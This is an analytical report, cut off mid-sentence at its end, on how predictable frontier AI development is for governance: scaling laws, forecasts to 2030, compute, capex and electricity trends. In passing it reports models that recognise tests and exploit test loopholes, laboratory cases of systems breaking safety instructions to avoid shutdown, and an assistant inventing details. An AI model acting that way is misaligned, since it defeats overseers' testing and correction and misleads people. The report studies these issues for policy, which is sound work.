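# Which Parts of Advanced AI Development Are Predictable Enough for Governance to Plan Around

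## What it takes to plan around AI development

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A single model of this kind, such as those behind ChatGPT, can draft letters, write software, answer chemistry questions and, with the right tools, carry out tasks on a computer by itself. A few companies build these models, at great expense. Governments have to decide whether to set rules before the models do harm or respond afterwards.

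Whether a government should write rules for AI now or wait depends a good deal on what it can predict. Some parts of AI development follow trends that researchers have measured for years, while other parts have surprised the people who build the models. A government therefore knows too little to write all its rules now for what models will be able to do in three years and how people will use them, but enough that it doesn't have to wait or prepare for almost anything. It needs to work out which parts it can plan around, and for what purpose.

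### From chips to users

To build a frontier model, a developer buys or rents tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and gathers an enormous collection of text, images and other material from across the internet, which its staff and contractors clean and filter. The next stage is pre-training, which takes weeks or months. The chips run the data through a neural network, a mathematical structure with a very large number of adjustable values called weights, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes. The number of arithmetic operations that training takes is the model's training compute, usually counted in FLOP (floating-point operations).

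Pre-training yields a base model with broad knowledge but little polish. In post-training, the developer refines the model, for example by rewarding answers that people prefer or solutions that a computer can check, and tests it between rounds until it meets the specification. Engineers then turn the model into a product by adding parts such as a chat window, web search and filters that block dangerous requests. The company may use the system internally before releasing it. For the public release, it either keeps the weights on its own servers and gives customers access over the internet, or publishes the weights as an open-weight model that anyone can download and run. The company then monitors and updates the system. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review with advisers from more than 30 countries and international bodies, puts the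 cost of data, labour and compute for a leading system at hundreds of millions of dollars.

A government can intervene at most stages of AI development. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) sorts the targets of governance into data, compute, models and deployment. Privacy and copyright law apply to training data. Chips are physical goods, so a state can restrict their sale, and researchers are looking for ways to verify where a chip is and what kind of work it is doing. A law can require a developer to test a model before release or to give outside examiners access to it. After release, the available tools are incident reports, conditions of use and lawsuits.

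Outsiders know little about how companies build and test most advanced models, and Bengio and colleagues single out the systems that companies use only internally. A rule that applies from the day of public release covers neither those systems nor the building and testing that come before release. Nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. Some governance tools may also be inadequate. Policymakers favor watermarking, which places hidden signals in AI-made content, but Reuel and colleagues find it unclear whether current methods achieve what policymakers want.

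Choosing where to intervene also requires a forecast. A state that regulates AI through large stocks of chips is assuming that frontier models will keep needing them. Pre-training does need them, but Bengio and colleagues report that since January 2025 more of the gains have come from post-training and from letting models compute for longer over each answer. They also describe distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate the outputs of a large one. Some researchers have tuned highly capable models this way on as few as 1,000 examples. Chips still matter, but a government that monitors only the largest training runs will see a smaller share of AI development than before.

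### Seven things to predict

"Predicting AI" can mean at least seven different things, and a forecaster may do well at one of them and badly at the next.

| Thing to predict | A question a government might ask |
|---|---|
| Inputs | How many chips will companies buy, and how much compute will the largest training run use? |
| Average performance | What will the best model score across a broad set of tests? |
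| Particular abilities | Will a model be able to guide a novice through making a pathogen? |
| Dates | In what year will AI systems do most of the work of AI research? |
| Behaviour | Will a model act in real use as it acted in tests? |
| Harm | How many people will suffer damage, and how badly? |
| Spread | How soon will an equally able model be free to download, and how fast will firms and public bodies adopt it? |

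More compute tends to bring better scores, and better scores tend to bring new abilities, but each is only a rough guide to the next. In July 2025, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal result, while leading systems still had trouble counting the objects in a picture. Someone who had correctly forecast average performance could have been badly wrong about either task. Harm is even harder to predict from ability. Bengio and colleagues cite a competition in which an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, but they say it is uncertain whether attackers or defenders will gain more from such help.

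A literature review, *Advanced AI Governance*, divides the unknowns more coarsely into technical ones (what AI will be able to do, when, and how it might cause harm), deployment ones (who will build it and how they will use it) and governance ones (when and how an intervention is likely to work). The governance unknowns are easy to forget. A government that plans three years ahead has to forecast its own parliament, courts and budget as well as the technology.

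### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

The economist Frank Knight drew the classic distinction between two ways of not knowing the future. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), he reserved "risk" for cases in which we know how outcomes are distributed across a group of similar instances, either by calculation or from past statistics. He used "uncertainty" for cases in which nobody can form such a group, generally because the situation is close to unique.

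Some AI failures are ordinary risks whose rate can be estimated. For example, if a shop's chatbot sometimes misstates the refund policy, the shop can test it on ten thousand old customer questions, count the wrong answers and expect about the same proportion next week, as long as neither the model nor the customers change much.

*How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* (Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé, 2026) uses cyberattacks as an example of uncertainty. We may know that advanced AI systems can help with certain cyber tasks but still be unable to estimate how much more frequent or severe attacks will become across an economy. The possible outcomes are familiar, but we have no sound way to assign probabilities to them.

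Stirling (2010), in *Keep it complex*, an essay on scientific advice, describes ignorance as the state in which "we don't know what we don't know". *Back to WHAT?*, an article on research ethics in the Covid-19 pandemic, defines it in a way that is easier to apply, as knowing only some of the possible outcomes. Stirling gives the example of halogenated hydrocarbons, chemicals that seemed inert and benign but turned out to be interfering with the ozone layer. Early official assessments did not include that outcome, so they did not consider how probable it was. Examples from AI can only suggest where such gaps might be. A model may gain an ability that nobody tests for because nobody has thought of it, or millions of AI agents belonging to different firms may affect one another in ways nobody has anticipated.

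The distinction between risk and uncertainty still matters even though forecasters put probabilities on unique events all the time. Knight accepted that someone facing a single case will estimate the odds and feel about them as they would about any other odds, but that person can't pool cases. An insurer can be wrong about each house and still predict the total losses on a street, whereas a government will meet the first model with some dangerous ability only once. Such estimates can also look much firmer than they are. Stirling gathered 63 studies of the health and environmental costs of energy technologies, a mature field. Many of the studies gave tiny error ranges or none, yet the results of equally authoritative studies differed by many orders of magnitude, enough to justify almost any ranking of the technologies.

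The worst kind of uncertainty for planning is what *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, a summary from the American research institute RAND, calls "deep uncertainty". The term applies when experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model of the system, the probabilities of its key variables, or how to value the outcomes. Forecasts will not end disputes over value, so the difficulty for planning lies with the models and the probabilities. AI progress up to 2030 is a fair example. Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that progress will slow or stop for lack of data or energy, continue at recent rates, or speed up dramatically because AI systems start to accelerate AI research. Each possibility rests on a different account of what drives progress, so people who hold different accounts do not settle much by averaging their estimates.

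### Predictable enough for what?

Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, begin with Allan Murphy's remark that weather forecasts "possess no intrinsic value" and acquire it through the decisions they influence. They describe a commuter deciding whether to take an umbrella, a governor who may have to evacuate a coastal city ahead of a hurricane, and an aid worker preparing for a drought. A forecast good enough for the commuter may be useless to the governor, who needs to know days ahead rather than the same afternoon, and for whom a mistake in either direction means serious harm rather than a wet coat. Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, used a simple model of costs and losses to explore how much the benefit of forecast information varies between users.

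How far ahead policymakers need to predict AI development depends on a measure's lead time, the time between the decision to adopt it and the date it takes effect. An agency might issue guidance within weeks, but a statute may need years for drafting, passage, a transition period and the hiring of inspectors.

A quantity is predictable enough for a given measure if the forecast error over the measure's lead time is too small to change which measure the government would choose. That is, if the government knew the future value in advance, it would choose the same measure wherever in the forecast range that value fell.

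Here is an invented example. Some quantity that matters to a regulator doubles every d months, so over a lead time of L months it grows by a factor of 2^(L/d). Half the experts think that d is 6 months and the other half think it is 9. (Measured doubling times in AI are also often a matter of months.)

| Lead time L | Growth if d = 6 | Growth if d = 9 | Ratio between the forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
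| 6 months | 2 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| 18 months | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| 24 months | 16 | 6.3 | 2.5 |
| 36 months | 64 | 16 | 4 |

The ratio in the last column is 2^(L/6 − L/9), or 2^(L/18), so the gap between the two camps' forecasts doubles every 18 months. The dispute hardly matters for a six-month rule, but for a three-year rule one camp expects four times as much as the other.

Whether that gap spoils the plan depends on the decision. Suppose the regulator thinks light inspection is right until the quantity has grown tenfold, and licensing is right after that. The fast forecast reaches tenfold growth at about 20 months and the slow one at about 30. With a lead time of 18 months, the regulator should choose inspection under either forecast. With 36 months, it should choose licensing under either, even though the forecasts are by then a factor of four apart. With 24 months, the right choice depends on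 which forecast is correct. A second regulator with the same technology and forecasts, but who would switch to licensing only at thirtyfold growth, could safely plan a rule 24 months ahead but not 36.

A government can also therefore improve its position without learning anything new about AI. Cutting the lead time from 36 months to 18 narrows the gap from fourfold to twofold. To achieve the same through better science, with the lead time still at 36 months, researchers would have to bring the slow estimate of d down from 9 months to 7.2.

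The example makes planning easier by assuming everyone agrees that the quantity will keep doubling. Under deep uncertainty they would disagree about that too, and a range from a to b that reflected this disagreement would be wider than any two values of d suggest. The example also ends on the day the rule takes effect. If nobody can amend the rule for some years afterwards, the forecast has to hold for those years as well.

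### Before the harm, after it, and in between

Acting in advance means setting rules, building capacity or imposing limits before harm occurs, for example by requiring a developer to obtain a licence before training a large model. Responding after events means relying on liability, enforcement, repair and new rules once someone has observed harm, as when a hospital sues after an AI-assisted attack on its network. Reuel and colleagues draw the same contrast between "ex ante rules" and "post hoc adjudication" as ways of enforcing compliance.

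Waiting for harm before acting also depends on prediction, because a response takes time. If a new statute follows the first serious harm by 18 months, and the dangerous quantity doubles every six months, that quantity will be eight times as large when the statute arrives. Waiting works if the harm is visible when it occurs, if someone can trace it to its cause, and if it stays repairable while the response gets under way. Policymakers who wait are predicting that all three conditions will hold. Bengio and colleagues use the term "evidence dilemma" for the resulting problem, in which early measures may be the wrong ones and late measures may not come in time.

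Many measures fall between acting in advance and responding after harm occurs. Requiring companies to disclose how they test their models, keeping a register of large training runs and employing government evaluators all happen before any harm. But they put few limits on what developers may build, and are useful largely because they make later action quicker and better informed. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025), which argues that regulators of AI face deep uncertainty and a persistent shortage of information, calls first for policymakers to have the capacity and resources for early action that they can scale up. Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé describe a guide that emphasizes resilience, which includes reducing vulnerabilities and limiting how far a harm can spread when nobody can say how likely it is. For example, a hospital that can work for a week without its network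 is better prepared for an outage, whatever the cause.

Measures like these pass the test more easily than limits do. In the invented example, a government would want its evaluators whether the quantity had grown sixteenfold or sixty-fourfold by the third year. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) similarly argues that sound public governance cannot depend on a single forecast of progress through 2030, and proposes controls that apply only under stated conditions. These measures still require some prediction. A disclosure form that covers only the size of training runs will miss gains from post-training, and evaluators hired to look for one danger may be poorly placed to notice another.

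## Frameworks that separate what is known from what is not

Since even flexible measures depend on some predictions, a government needs a way to sort the predictions it can rely on from the ones it can't. Researchers and international bodies have published several frameworks for doing this since 2022. They largely agree on what is predictable today but disagree about whether the unpredictable part will shrink.

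### Smooth averages, sudden abilities

The usual starting point is *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, a paper from Anthropic (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022). It argues that developers can predict fairly precisely how much better a larger model will be in general, but not which specific tasks it will be able to do.

"In general" refers to the model's loss, a number that measures how badly it predicts text. When developers increase a model's size, data and compute together, the loss falls along a regular curve. One simple formula, called a scaling law, fits dozens of data points over several orders of magnitude. Models with lower loss also tend to do better on many tasks.

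Performance on a single task can jump abruptly as models get larger, even while average performance across tasks improves smoothly. Versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion weights added three-digit numbers correctly less than 1% of the time. The version with 13 billion weights was correct 8% of the time, and the one with 175 billion was correct 80% of the time. DeepMind's Gopher showed a similar jump on a multiple-choice test of knowledge and understanding, where guessing gives 25%. Versions with fewer than 6 billion weights scored under 30%, and the full version, with 280 billion, scored 60%. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to the weather, where seasonal averages are easier to predict than a particular day. Each task is such a small part of what a model does that an abrupt change in one has little effect on the average.

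The word "abruptly" needs qualifying, because the number of weights grew more than 13-fold, from 13 billion to 175 billion, and nobody can tell from those two points what a version with 50 billion would have scored. Researchers have since argued over whether such jumps are real or result from how they score the tests. The distinction may matter little to a government, because companies also release models in steps and the public never uses the versions in between.

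Ganguli and colleagues add two further sources of surprise. People can type anything into a language model, so an ability may stay unknown until somebody happens to ask for it. To demonstrate this, they had models predict whether defendants would reoffend, a task they thought no language model should do. Using a dataset on more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, they gave models of increasing size the same short descriptions that an earlier study had shown to human volunteers. The largest model was right 63% of the time, compared with 66% for COMPAS, an existing algorithm for scoring the same risk. When the description mentioned race, the model's false alarm rate was 2.21 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones, compared with 1.92 times for COMPAS. Nobody had built the models to predict reoffending, but both the ability and the bias emerged as the models got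 larger.

The other source is the output, which can vary even when the question stays the same. When an AI assistant was asked to say something offensive, it instead listed offences by other AI systems and made up some of the details.

They also found that the share of rude or disrespectful language in the models' output rose smoothly with model size. This complicates the division between smooth averages and surprising particulars, because a specific harmful tendency can follow a predictable curve if someone has thought to measure it.

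The paper is most useful on timing, because it explains how predictable average improvement and unpredictable specific abilities cause problems together. Predictable improvement encourages companies to invest, because they can estimate what a larger model will cost and how much better it will be on average. About a year after OpenAI announced GPT-3, developers in several countries announced models of the same scale. Companies then release models without knowing everything the models can do. Tests on smaller models may not help much, because some abilities appear only in large ones. A government can therefore expect more capable models and hire examiners in time, but it may be unable to write all the tests until the model exists. The paper's recommendations include computing facilities that would let researchers outside the companies study models of this size.

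Their evidence comes from a period when developers improved models mainly by making them larger. Post-training and longer computation per answer now matter too, so a curve drawn against size alone is a weaker guide than it was in 2022.

### Evidence that arrives late

The International AI Safety Report, by Bengio and colleagues, reviews what is known about the risks of AI, including those from models already in use, whereas Ganguli and colleagues asked what a developer can know before training a model. Governments started the series after the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, and the report is written for them. It makes no policy recommendations.

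The International AI Safety Report aims to help policymakers with the "evidence dilemma", the choice between acting too early and waiting too long. The dilemma arises because AI systems gain abilities quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is difficult to assess. One danger of acting early is that a measure that doesn't work may become entrenched.

More research would help much more with some kinds of missing evidence than with others. Criminals use AI for scams, blackmail and non-consensual sexual images. Bengio and colleagues find plenty of documented cases but little systematic data on how common or severe these harms are. Better crime statistics and surveys could fill much of that gap.

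Testing before release is a harder problem. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous ability could go undetected even if developers ran more tests of the same kind.

Biological weapons raise a different difficulty, because nobody can watch novices try to build one to find out whether a model helps them. In 2025, several companies tested new models and could not rule out that they would meaningfully help a novice build such a weapon, so they released the models with additional safeguards. This was a much lower bar for acting than proof of danger, and the companies could adjust the safeguards later.

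Bengio and colleagues hope that a clear understanding of the risks will let institutions respond to each in proportion to its severity and likelihood. But the likelihood of several of these risks is unknown.

The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) also describes an evidence dilemma, but leaves out the danger of entrenching a bad rule. The 40-member panel, which the General Assembly set up in 2025, writes only that policymakers need evidence for their decisions and that it may be too late by the time the evidence exists. Its findings are still relevant to the omitted danger. The panel counts dozens of governance instruments already in use around the world and finds that they rarely come with any measurement of whether they work.

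The panel considers recent trends in AI ability reasonably well measured. It cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. If that continues, the panel expects AI agents, which plan and act towards a goal by themselves, to soon complete tasks that take programmers days or weeks. It is much less confident about how AI systems will behave. It sees no scientific guarantee that agents will follow instructions, and cites laboratory cases in which systems violated safety instructions to avoid being shut down. It also expects new risks from agents that interact with one another.

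The panel also asks who holds the knowledge. Most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess frontier models. The panel cites estimates that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China 15%. A company may therefore know things about its model that no regulator knows, and a regulator in one country may know things that regulators elsewhere can't check. Regulators who lack this knowledge don't automatically benefit when companies or better-informed regulators do more research.

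The panel's mandate is to inform policy without prescribing it, so its members do not say when governments should act. At the launch, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told governments "do not wait" (UN News, 2026), but that was his political judgement rather than a finding of the panel.

AI capabilities can change substantially between the panel's annual reports. At the doubling times the panel cites, the length of tasks that AI can complete grows between threefold and eightfold in a year. Mila, the Montreal research institute that Bengio founded, says the next report will inform a UN meeting in New York in May 2027. The panel plans shorter briefs before then, which will matter if governments are to use its work as more than a record of the previous year's models.

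### Four futures for 2030

Bengio and colleagues consider a range of outcomes plausible for 2030, from a plateau to dramatic acceleration. This range draws partly on work at the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation for economic policy, where Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) built four scenarios for *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*. They reviewed the literature, interviewed nine specialists in computer science and robotics, and used foresight methods such as horizon scanning, a systematic search for early signs of change. They then extrapolated existing trends to make the scenarios more concrete, and an OECD expert group reviewed the result. The scenarios reflect information up to October 2025.

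Each scenario includes a score for AI, from 1 to 5, on each of nine abilities, including language, problem solving and physical manipulation. A 5 is roughly human level, and the best systems of late 2024 scored 2 or 3 on all nine.

| Scenario | What the best AI systems can do in 2030 |
|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Quickly do some tasks that take people hours, with frequent errors and substantial human support |
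| Progress slows | Do clearly defined tasks that take people hours or days, with people reviewing important decisions |
| Progress continues | Do many professional tasks on a computer that might take a person a month, under high-level direction |
| Progress accelerates | Match or surpass people at cognitive tasks, while robots still lag in most roles |

Hobbs and colleagues give no probabilities and conclude that the evidence is too weak to discount any of the four. They point out that scaling laws are patterns in past data, and that no theory guarantees further scaling will bring useful improvements. Training models to reason step by step has produced rapid gains, but mostly in subjects such as mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, and those gains may not carry over to messier work. Current systems are also poor at continual learning, which people do all the time. However,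 developers already use AI to write code and improve algorithms, which could speed up AI progress.

Their numbers for the accelerating scenario help to explain why a few years of data can't decide the matter. They assume that the length of task AI can complete keeps doubling, and that each doubling comes 10% faster than the one before. Suppose the first doubling takes seven months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last. The third doubling then ends in month 19, against month 21 if the pace had stayed constant. Noise in the measurements could easily hide a difference of two months. By month 57, the accelerating path has made 16 doublings and the steady path just over eight. The first has grown about 65,000-fold and the second about 280-fold. (Carried further, the accelerating rule would give infinitely many doublings by month 70, so it can only hold for a while.)

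"Not ruled out" is a weak claim, and it doesn't mean that the four scenarios are equally likely. The interviewed experts mostly expected abilities in line with the two middle scenarios, although all of them considered a wide range plausible and had little confidence in their own predictions. The stalling scenario, in which progress stops at the level of late 2025, is now hard to defend, because by July 2026 the United Nations panel was describing progress as rapid and in some areas accelerating. Progress could still level off at a higher point before 2030.

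The three international documents are also not independent. Bengio chairs the safety report, co-chairs the UN panel and was one of the OECD's nine interviewees. Six of the other eight were senior advisers to the safety report. All three documents may be right, but a government that finds the same wide range of futures in each should not count this as three separate confirmations.

Hobbs and colleagues advise policymakers to consider all the scenarios, which shifts attention from when to act to which measures would be worth having in every case. The UK's Government Office for Science, working with other departments, has taken the same approach. Its *AI Scenarios 2030* offers scenarios for testing policies and stresses that they are not predictions. Scenarios work well for finding measures that are cheap and useful in every scenario. They help less with an expensive measure that is useful in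 only one, because the decision then depends on how likely that scenario is.

### Unpredictability built into the system

Hobbs and colleagues blame their wide range on the current state of the evidence. In *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, Noam Kolt, Michal Shur-Ofry and Reuven Cohen are less hopeful. They treat AI, together with the companies, users and infrastructure around it, as a complex system, meaning one whose many parts interact in such a way that you can know each part and still not know how the whole will behave. Financial markets and insect colonies are standard examples. On this view, unpredictability comes from how the system is put together, and better measurement will reduce it only so far.

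One reason is feedback, as when algorithms that predict house prices influence those prices, which then influence the next predictions. Another is cascades, as when a power cut brings down internet connections, which can cause further power cuts. AI is vulnerable to cascades because many products run on a few underlying models, so a defect in one model can appear at once in every product that runs on it. Shared defects also weaken the insurer's method of pooling cases, which works well only when failures are mostly independent.

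Kolt and colleagues accept that some trends in AI development are regular. Training compute grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and 2024, and loss falls predictably as developers scale up. They also think a system that works in a closed environment probably poses less severe risks than one connected to many other systems. A government could therefore make a reasonable guess about where surprises would do the most damage, even if it could not predict what they would be.

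Kolt and colleagues are less convincing when they compare new abilities to phase transitions, such as water freezing at a certain temperature. People have watched water freeze so many times that anyone with a thermometer can predict when it will happen. The analogy therefore supports the idea that abilities arrive suddenly, but not that they are impossible to predict. Feedback and cascades are a stronger argument for lasting unpredictability. The evidence for them in power grids and markets is good, but Kolt and colleagues say only that similar dynamics "could—and perhaps already do" arise in AI.

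Regulation has to meet three requirements, the first of which is the ability to act early and on a large scale. Closing borders can stop an epidemic at the start, when officials know little about the disease, but may achieve nothing later, when they know a lot. The case for a strong measure can therefore weaken as the evidence improves. Scale matters because human inspectors cannot check every use of, say, a popular automated trading tool, so automated oversight may be necessary despite its faults.

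Regulation should also adapt. Kolt and colleagues compared frameworks from the United States, China and the European Union and found that each could be revised, but found no statement of what information should prompt a revision. They see an advantage in this omission, since a detailed list of triggers would be another attempt to foresee everything. Their comparison also shows a drawback of easy revision: a president could easily change the US executive order on AI of October 2023, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

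The last demand is a lower threshold of evidence for systems whose failures can spread. A regulator might tighten a safety standard based on interim results from red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave, rather than wait for the final results. Kolt and colleagues argue that when harm spreads exponentially, delay multiplies the damage, whereas the burden of an extra safeguard usually grows only linearly. The argument doesn't apply to harms that stay contained, so a regulator has to judge in advance which kind it is facing. Kolt and colleagues leave it to future work to say how to do that in particular settings.

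They criticise the EU's AI Act on similar grounds. The Act defines systemic risk as "actual or reasonably foreseeable" negative effects, and they think this definition largely ignores harms that cascade in unforeseen ways. The criticism is fair, but a court can hardly punish a company for failing to prevent something that no one could have foreseen. Duties to keep records and report incidents avoid this problem because a company can fulfil them without foreseeing the harm, and the Act includes such duties for high-risk systems.

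### What policy proposals take for granted

Policy proposals also contain predictions, often unstated. In *AI Governance at the Frontier*, Narayanan, Ji and colleagues (2025) at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) looked for these unstated predictions in five American proposals. The five were OpenAI's 2023 approach to frontier risk, a plan from three civil society groups called *Zero Trust AI Governance*, an academic paper on regulating frontier AI, the Californian bill SB 1047 and a framework from members of Congress.

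For each proposal, Narayanan and colleagues asked why to govern, what to govern, who should do it and how, and then identified the conditions the proposal needs to succeed. Most proposals need enough people with AI expertise and sound processes for managing AI, but they differ on which techniques reduce risk most effectively. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that governments invest in the conditions that several proposals share, because that investment will be useful whichever proposal they adopt.

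One such condition is that somebody can identify and track a dangerous ability before it causes harm. OpenAI's proposal relies heavily on this. The company gave named teams the job of identifying, tracking and preparing for frontier risks, and it placed the main decision at deployment rather than during training. If a model can recognise a test and behave differently in it, as Bengio and colleagues report, a decision at that point may rest on misleading test results. *Zero Trust AI Governance* depends less on such foresight. It would have agencies enforce existing consumer, competition and anti-discrimination law, ban some uses and bring in independent auditors after release. It still relies on a prediction that agencies will have the funding and willingness to enforce the law.

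Predictions about institutions can fail as quickly as predictions about technology. OpenAI's proposal gave the company's Superalignment team the job of keeping very advanced AI aligned with human intentions. OpenAI had disbanded the team by the time Narayanan and colleagues published their analysis about two years later.

Narayanan and colleagues left out the question of when to govern because the proposals rarely discussed the order of measures. They acknowledge that timing can lead people to quite different approaches. The proposals' omission is serious because a licence that needs trained inspectors, for example, will fail if it takes effect before anyone has trained them. If a proposal omits the order or lead time of a measure, readers also can't tell how far ahead the forecast behind it must hold.

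### A gap in knowledge or a permanent feature

| Framework | What it sorts | Treated as predictable | Treated as unpredictable | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ganguli and colleagues | Properties of large models | Loss and average performance | Particular abilities, inputs and outputs | Build outside research capacity; some abilities appear only in the large model |
| Bengio and colleagues | Evidence on abilities and risks | Continued improvement, if trends hold | Pace to 2030; likelihood of several harms | Both early and late action can fail |
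| United Nations | Evidence, and who has access to it | Recent trends in task length | Behaviour of agents; effects of existing rules | Evidence may come too late; no prescription |
| Hobbs and colleagues | Possible futures for 2030 | Current trends, for a limited time | Which of four scenarios will occur | Plan for all four |
| Kolt and colleagues | Properties of complex systems | Growth in inputs; typical patterns of spread | Particular abilities and cascades | Act early on incomplete evidence, then adapt |
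| Narayanan and colleagues | Assumptions in five proposals | Usefulness of expertise and sound processes | Which techniques reduce risk | Left out |

The main disagreement is about whether unpredictability is a gap that research can close or is permanent. The UN panel is closest to the first view, describing gaps that investments in evaluation and national expertise would close. Kolt and colleagues hold the second view. They say nobody is likely to forecast precisely how AI systems will affect one another once companies use them to test and improve other AI systems. Ganguli and colleagues leave the question open, saying only that it is not clear when or why abilities appear suddenly.

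People who disagree about whether AI development is predictable can both be right, because they may be talking about different things. Researchers can learn whether a given model helps novices with dangerous biology, and they can count AI-assisted frauds. They are much less likely to predict correctly what millions of interacting agents will do, partly because people react to forecasts. If a company hears that its next model will probably be dangerous and adds safeguards, the forecast may turn out wrong because the company acted on it.

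Even when research can close a gap, it may not do so in time. Suppose evaluators need a year to develop a reliable test for some ability, and every nine months a new generation of models makes the existing test unreliable. Each test is a scientific advance, but most of the time the regulator has no reliable test. For planning purposes the gap is then permanent, even if research could close it in theory. The International AI Safety Report offers a small piece of evidence about the trend. Reliable testing before release became harder between its first edition in January 2025 and its second in February 2026, although researchers had learned more about the models.

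A government that believes the gap will close soon can spend heavily on evaluation and delay its strictest rules until the results arrive. The essay *AI as Normal Technology* offers a reason to think there is time for this, because it predicts that society will adopt AI slowly. A government that believes the gap will stay open needs rules that work without a good forecast, such as if-then commitments, under which specified safeguards take effect when a specified ability appears. Someone still has to notice that the ability has appeared, so even a government that has given up on forecasting will need evaluators.

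## Chips, money, electricity and training compute

Kolt and colleagues doubt that anyone can forecast AI in much detail, but accept that its inputs grow along regular trends. A government that plans around those trends assumes it can foresee new chips and data centres years ahead, and usually also that more compute means a more capable model. The first assumption has held fairly well, apart from some large errors about money. The second was a reasonable approximation until about 2024 and has been much less reliable since.

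### Years of notice

A developer can change its training method in weeks, but a new data centre needs a site, a building, chips and a lot of electricity. *The IEA Weighs in*, by the newsletter writer currentclimatedp, cites waiting times from the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that collects energy statistics. Data-centre developers wait one to two years for high-end memory chips, two to three for transformers and five for gas turbines. TechRadar's *Power demands at AI data centers set to double by 2030* gives one to five years for a renewable power project and several times that for transmission lines.

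Outsiders can watch much of this happen. Developers apply for planning permission and grid connections, and listed companies tell investors what they spend. The IEA also uses satellite images to track 93 large sites built for AI. Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026) gives their estimated capacity as 17 gigawatts (GW) in September 2026, ten times as much as two years earlier, and about 50 GW once construction ends. That averages roughly 180 megawatts per site today and 540 when complete. Governments can therefore already see most of the sites where the largest clusters will be in 2028.

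Applications are a worse guide than construction sites, because developers apply for far more than they build. The IEA says planned data centres in Denmark, Finland, Northern Virginia and Texas would need far more power than the local grids can support, and that some will never be built. Companies have proposed 70 GW of power plants at data centres, but only 5.6 GW is under construction, according to currentclimatedp. If a government counts only the sites where work has begun, it gets less notice but a much more reliable number.

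### How earlier forecasts did

The easiest input to look up is capital expenditure (capex), which is spending on long-lived assets such as buildings and computers. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the combined capex of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft at over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. The four companies expect to spend $720–740 billion over the whole year, most of it on AI and related cloud services.

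Financial analysts' average forecasts of this spending were far too low in both 2024 and 2025, according to the investment bank Goldman Sachs. Late in 2025 the analysts again expected growth to slow sharply. Goldman's own strategists told clients in January 2026 that spending would beat those estimates but grow more slowly than before (Fortune, 2026), but by the third quarter it was growing faster.

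| Forecast | When made | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Capex grows about 20% in 2024 | Start of 2024 | Over 50% |
| Capex grows about 20% in 2025 | Start of 2025 | Over 50% |
| Capex growth slows to 25% by the end of 2026 | Late 2025 | 84% in the third quarter of 2026 |
| The four companies' own plans for 2026: at least $640 billion | January 2026 | $720–740 billion expected by October |
| IEA projection for data-centre electricity in 2025 | April 2025 | Growth of 17%, in line with the projection |

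The companies' own plans were off by 12 to 16%, which is accurate enough for most purposes. The analysts' forecasts were much worse, and always too low. Raising the forecasts to correct for this would be risky, because spending now depends on outside investors. S&P Global's *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), published in September, found that the build-out did not yet have the kind of financing that made the dot-com boom fragile. A few weeks later, Google, Amazon and Meta all reported negative free cash flow for the quarter, meaning that they had spent more than their businesses brought in. Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) reports that the four companies lost $900 billion in market value in a day, and that Alphabet (Google's parent) and Meta plan to raise a combined $180 billion by selling shares.

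Analysts now expect growth in spending to end after 2027. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows the largest cloud companies spending $777 billion in 2026, about $1.1 trillion in 2027 and roughly the same each year until 2030. These yearly figures add up to almost the same amount as S&P Global's total of $5.3 trillion by 2030, so the two probably come from the same analysts rather than from independent forecasts. Given the analysts' record, their forecast of flat spending after 2027 deserves little weight.

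Electricity has been easier to forecast. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* projects that data centres' electricity use will rise from 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2025 to 950 TWh in 2030, about 3% of the world's electricity. This is close to the agency's 2025 projection, and its later *World Energy Outlook 2026* raises the 2030 figure only to 1,000 TWh. Investment has boomed over that time, but shortages of memory, chip packaging and grid equipment have kept the forecast down. A company can always commit more money, for instance by ordering years ahead (Google alone has $924 billion of future purchase commitments), but it can't run chips that haven't been made or connect them to a grid with no spare capacity. For example, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that Microsoft spent less than analysts predicted because its suppliers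 were late with new capacity, while its finance chief said demand still exceeded supply.

I would not put much weight on one good year, and the total for all data centres doesn't show how fast use is growing at the AI-focused ones, which matters most here. Their electricity use grew 50% in 2025. The IEA expects it to triple by 2030, which is about 25% a year, half the 2025 rate. If the shortages ease sooner than the IEA expects, its forecast will be too low.

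The shortages make it fairly safe to put an upper limit on how much compute the industry can have in two or three years, because the equipment has to be on order already. They don't guarantee any minimum, since investors could lose interest as soon as next month.

### Counting operations

Some laws use these inputs directly. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply to a model or its developer. The developer can estimate before training starts whether a model will exceed it.

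The usual rule of thumb is

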